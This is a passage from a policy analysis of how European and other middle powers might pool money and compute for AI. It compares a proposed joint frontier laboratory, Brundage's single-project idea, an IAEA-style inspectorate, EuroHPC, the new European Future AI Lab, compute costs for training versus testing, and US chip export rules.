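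Member countries would have the final say through a Member Representative Board. Two boards of independent experts, one for the mission and one for scaling and deployment, would give public feedback but not control the laboratory. The first members would come from the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later in tiers, which would protect sensitive technology.

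Tiers would ease the fear of helping a rival, but governments in a lower tier would get less from membership and so would have the least reason to stay after an election.

Most of the money would come from the EU, the members and companies. The laboratory could earn more by licensing its technology and renting out compute. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend that the EU create it as a Joint Undertaking, a legal form for partnerships under EU law. This could save years because the members would not need to negotiate a new treaty and have every parliament ratify it. But Britain and Canada would be helping to fund a laboratory governed by EU laws they do not help to write.

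Under the plan, the laboratory should improve Europe's economy and security from its first day, and later be able to work responsibly on the world's most advanced systems. If money became tight, the safety work would probably suffer first, because accidents that did not happen are harder to count than new companies, which ministers can count within a few years.

Petropoulos and colleagues published the plan a week after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $100 billion data-centre project. They warned against defeatism and pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done well with comparatively few resources. They were partly right. Chinese open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier but have not overtaken it, and American companies now spend far more than they did then.

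### Brundage's case for a single project

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, would go much further than Petropoulos and colleagues. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes that a growing coalition of companies and countries merge their work into one civilian project, which would eventually become the world's leading AI developer.

Superhuman AI would put everyone at risk, so Brundage thinks it should be accountable to everyone and benefit everyone. He also argues that competition wastes expertise. Today, the best security engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one developer, which may not be the one with the most capable model. A joint project could use both. If the project were far ahead of everyone else, it could also take its time when it found a problem, whereas a company with close rivals is under pressure to continue.

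The partners would begin with secure chips and data centres. According to Brundage, no AI data centre today is both large and secure. Several companies could share one protected site, with the government providing power and guards and each company keeping its own chips. The partners would next pool their safety research and agree on a plan for building systems well beyond human intelligence. They would build those systems only after these steps, and then distribute smaller versions around the world. Brundage puts capabilities work late because thieves would probably steal any advance the project could not protect.

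He is not certain this is the right plan, and says it still lacks a detailed proposal that would give companies and governments a reason to join. Some of his security measures also make the project harder to trust. He would try dividing the most valuable technical secrets among the staff so that one leaker could not give everything away, but outsiders might then struggle to find out what the project was doing. If the US National Security Agency tested the project's defences, other members might suspect that American intelligence had taken control.

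The argument that a joint project could take its time also works only if no serious rival stays outside it. If American and European companies merged but Chinese ones did not, the joint project might hurry for the same reasons that companies do now. Secure chips and data centres would be useful anyway, because they protect a model whoever owns it. Brundage wants governments and companies to start on them even if they never create the joint project.

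### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Critics who want binding limits on AI regard a joint laboratory as a distraction. They think governments mainly lack the power and will to stop dangerous development, and that more research would not provide either. In their view, a new laboratory would start behind the leading companies and become one more competitor, while a new testing institute could find dangers but could not make anyone act on them.

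These critics want governments to agree first on "red lines", for instance on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. An inspectorate would then check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both called for an agency of this kind, although Hassabis has also said the world will need a CERN for advanced AI.

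Governments could agree on rules before creating the institution, much as they did with the ozone agreements. For nuclear inspections, they created the institution first, founding the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. The agency already had trained inspectors when the treaty gave it a much bigger job, which is a reason to build technical capacity early.

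The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States, China and the other three recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. But an AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, because they have most of the frontier models. The United States voted against appointing a UN panel that only writes reports, so it is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors soon.

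An AI inspectorate would also need pooled resources, including its own testers and compute, because it could not reasonably rely on companies to check themselves. The IAEA similarly has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, where scientists analyse samples that inspectors collect, and its members support its regular work with assessed contributions.

Governments have not built anything like Seibersdorf for AI. As of early December 2026, no group of governments was publicly known to jointly own a facility for testing AI models. In the Network's joint exercises, each institute used its own staff and equipment.

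### EuroHPC and Canada's entry

European governments have pooled a great deal of computing power for other purposes. The EU set up the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) in 2018 to buy and run supercomputers with national governments. *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the network includes 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories", which support researchers and startups.

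EuroHPC paid half of the roughly €500 million cost of JUPITER, its most powerful supercomputer, which is in Jülich, Germany. The German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest. The partners divide its computing time roughly in proportion to what they paid. On EuroHPC's governing board, the European Commission holds half the votes and the participating states share the other half.

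This arrangement protects EuroHPC fairly well from a change of government in any one country. A new minister can cut the national share of funding for a future machine, but the EU's share comes from a seven-year budget. EuroHPC's funding will be more at risk as the current budget nears its end in 2027.

Britain offers some evidence that joint computing projects are less likely to be cancelled than national ones. A Conservative government joined EuroHPC in May 2024. Three months later, the new Labour government cancelled an £800 million national supercomputer that the Conservatives had promised for Edinburgh, but it kept Britain in EuroHPC. Labour revived the Edinburgh project the following year. However, Britain takes part in only some of EuroHPC's work, so leaving would have saved little money.

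Canada joined on 30 October 2026, as part of a wider agreement with the EU. Canadian researchers and businesses will be able to apply for time on JUPITER but are not guaranteed a fixed share. Canada is also building its own public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million programme. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that the machine could become part of the European network. If Canada keeps control of the machine, the arrangement will count as information sharing, not pooling.

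EuroHPC's next machines should be much larger. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported the start of the bidding in July. Loupia's *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* (2026) adds that Brussels is offering €5 billion, with the support of 18 member states, and hopes to raise the total above €30 billion. Governments and private investors would therefore have to provide at least five-sixths of the money. Investors will want paying customers, so safety testers may struggle to get computing time unless the contracts reserve some for them.

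### The European Future AI Lab

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint AI laboratory at a summit in Paris, with the European Commission's support. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes the laboratory as a non-profit for research that would take too long for private investors and need too much computing power for universities. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

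The laboratory will begin with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The governments plan to contribute 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years. A GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour, so this is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously (100 million ÷ 8,760 hours in a year). At a hypothetical price of €2 per GPU hour, the five years of computing time would be worth €1 billion.

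Contributions of computing time should cause less trouble than the reactor parts that ITER's members supply. If one country provides its hours late, researchers can usually run the same job on another country's machine.

The governments have not yet settled how much each will contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*. New ministers could still reduce the amounts. France elects a president in April 2027, just as the laboratory is due to start, and Emmanuel Macron cannot stand again. Italy and Poland are due to hold parliamentary elections by the end of 2027.

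The founders plan to run the laboratory as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, governed by an assembly of its members. Member states must hold a majority of the votes, so the companies could supply most of the initial money without controlling the laboratory. The laboratory's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

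The founders say they want to keep talented researchers in Europe, make scientific breakthroughs and produce new companies. None of these aims includes testing models or making them safer. Independence was the main theme in Paris. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quotes Commission President Ursula von der Leyen as saying that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. These restrictions seem to have made Europeans more willing to pool resources, mainly so that they depend less on others.

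| | EuroHPC | European Future AI Lab | Centre for Future Generations plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage** | Running since 2018 | Launched, with work due to start in 2027 | Proposal |
| **Who pays** | The EU, governments and, for gigafactories, private investors | Companies, with computing time from governments | The EU, member countries and companies |
| **Who decides** | The Commission and participating states, with half the votes each | An assembly in which states hold the majority | A board of member countries |
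| **Safety mandate** | None | Not among its stated aims | Research on reliable and trustworthy AI |

### Training is expensive, testing much less so

Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, or roughly $600 million a day, on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The table uses an assumed exchange rate of $1.10 per euro.

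| Project | Amount | Equivalent in Amazon's 2026 capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| **European Future AI Lab, initial funding** | €1bn | 2 days |
| **EU money for gigafactories** | €5bn | 9 days |
| **Target for all gigafactory funding** | €30bn | 55 days |
| **Centre for Future Generations plan, three years** | €30–35bn | 55 to 64 days |

The comparison is a little unfair, because Amazon also builds warehouses, and its data centres mostly serve customers. But a joint laboratory that trained frontier models would have to compete with several companies of this size. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports a 77% rise in capital spending in a year. To match that growth, members would have to raise their contributions by more than three-quarters every year. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports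 that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager has an even bigger ambition, for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030.

If a computing centre as old as CERN's 1959 accelerator had replaced its chips every five years, it would now be on its fourteenth set. If members bought each set all at once, they would have an obvious time to leave when those chips became outdated.

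They could avoid this by replacing a fifth of the chips each year. Suppose a full set costs €1 billion and loses its value evenly over five years. With yearly replacement, the site would always hold chips worth between €400 million and €600 million, and a member that left would lose its share of them.

Testing takes far less computing than training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the Network's first joint exercise, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. A large round of agent tests might consist of 1,000 tasks with ten attempts at each. At the July 2025 exercise's standard limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the tests would use at most 25 billion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training requires about three times as much computation per token as running the finished model:

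(3 × 15.6 trillion) ÷ 25 billion ≈ 1,900

Training therefore took about 1,900 times as much computation as the tests would. Meta used roughly 31 million GPU hours for training. Chips usually work less efficiently when they run agents, but even if the tests took five times as long as this ratio implies, they would need only about 80,000 GPU hours. With 100 million GPU hours a year, the European Future AI Lab could run more than 1,200 such rounds.

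Middle powers can easily afford ordinary testing, though harder tests may need ten times as many tokens and some safety research involves training models repeatedly. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that €400 million would buy and connect about 5,000 advanced chips, or €80,000 per chip. (Companies were already building clusters of more than 100,000 of the same chips in early 2025.) A testing cluster of 1,000 chips would cost about €80 million and could run around 100 large rounds of testing a year. If the Network's nine members other than the United States split the cost equally, each would pay just under €9 million, plus electricity and staff.

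A shared computing cluster would not solve the problem of access to models, because testers can use their own chips only for open-weight models or for models whose developers let them hold a copy of the weights. A company might be more willing to trust one very secure joint site with its weights than nine separate institutes, but the US government could still object.

### Chips that Washington can withhold

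American export law would affect any of these facilities because it covers even chips made abroad with American technology. JUPITER alone has about 24,000 Nvidia processors.

American export rules can treat members of the same laboratory differently. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let 18 allies and partners buy advanced chips with few restrictions and limited sales to most other countries. Five founders of the European Future AI Lab were among the 18, but Poland and Luxembourg were not. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it. Under a similar rule, the laboratory might have to concentrate its machines in the favoured countries, which would then have more control over them than the other members.

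Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not legally import. Under a newer rule, in force since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips need an American licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects to take twice as long between major releases if it loses all access to rented computing.

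A shared European centre that serves businesses may therefore have to check who is behind each application. A global laboratory with China as a full member would face a much bigger problem, because it might need the US government's permission to buy its main equipment. The rule is a serious obstacle to any joint computing centre between rivals, even one used only for safety research.

Members would have trouble buying AI chips elsewhere. The US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules. European companies are working on alternatives, and BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML promised in Paris to create large chip design centres. But Hürriyet Daily News says these centres will concentrate on cars, aircraft and robots, which need different chips from those that train frontier models.

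If the United States stopped selling chips, those already installed would keep working. A testing cluster could probably operate for several years while its members negotiated, but a laboratory trying to build the best models would fall behind almost at once.

### What else could middle powers do?

Middle powers can keep some technological independence if they act together, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The case for joint action is strong, but it does not show what they should do together.

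Winter-Levy treats joint frontier models as one option among several and asks which strategies suit different futures. The answer depends on how fast the best models improve and how far ahead they are of open or cheap alternatives, so the prospects for a joint frontier laboratory vary considerably.

| Future | Prospects for a joint frontier laboratory |
|---|---|
| **Fast progress, large gap** | Members would need it most, but would find it hardest to keep up |
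| **Fast progress, small gap** | It would duplicate much of what members could download |
| **Slow progress, large gap** | It would have time to catch up and give members something they could not get elsewhere |
| **Slow progress, small gap** | Members would probably gain more by putting existing models to use |

The case for building a joint laboratory is clear only if AI progress is slow and open-weight models are far behind closed ones. Progress is currently fast, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. The gap could widen if the leading companies stopped others from copying their methods, and governments that had not invested in a laboratory might then regret it.

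Winter-Levy prefers leverage in the supply chain, which would be valuable in almost any scenario and especially when AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers. The Netherlands has strong leverage through ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. An American official who wanted to cut off Dutch access to a model would have to consider how the Dutch might respond.

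Most countries cannot create another ASML, and this kind of leverage takes a long time to develop. Taiwan started investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Dutch leverage is also limited, because ASML makes some essential parts in California. Poland or Canada could benefit from that leverage only if the Dutch government were willing to risk a major company's business for them. An agreement to respond together might help, but a new Dutch government could refuse to carry it out.

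Governments can also spend money on using existing models well, or negotiate guaranteed access to American ones. Both are cheaper than building a frontier laboratory, but they leave countries dependent on US government decisions.

A joint testing cluster would suit this uncertainty better. Governments will need to know what a model can do whether they buy it, download it or build it themselves, and the chips would cost less than a tenth of the European Future AI Lab's initial funding. But a testing cluster would create few jobs or companies and would not give Europe a frontier model of its own, so a minister who wants either will probably find the larger laboratory easier to defend.
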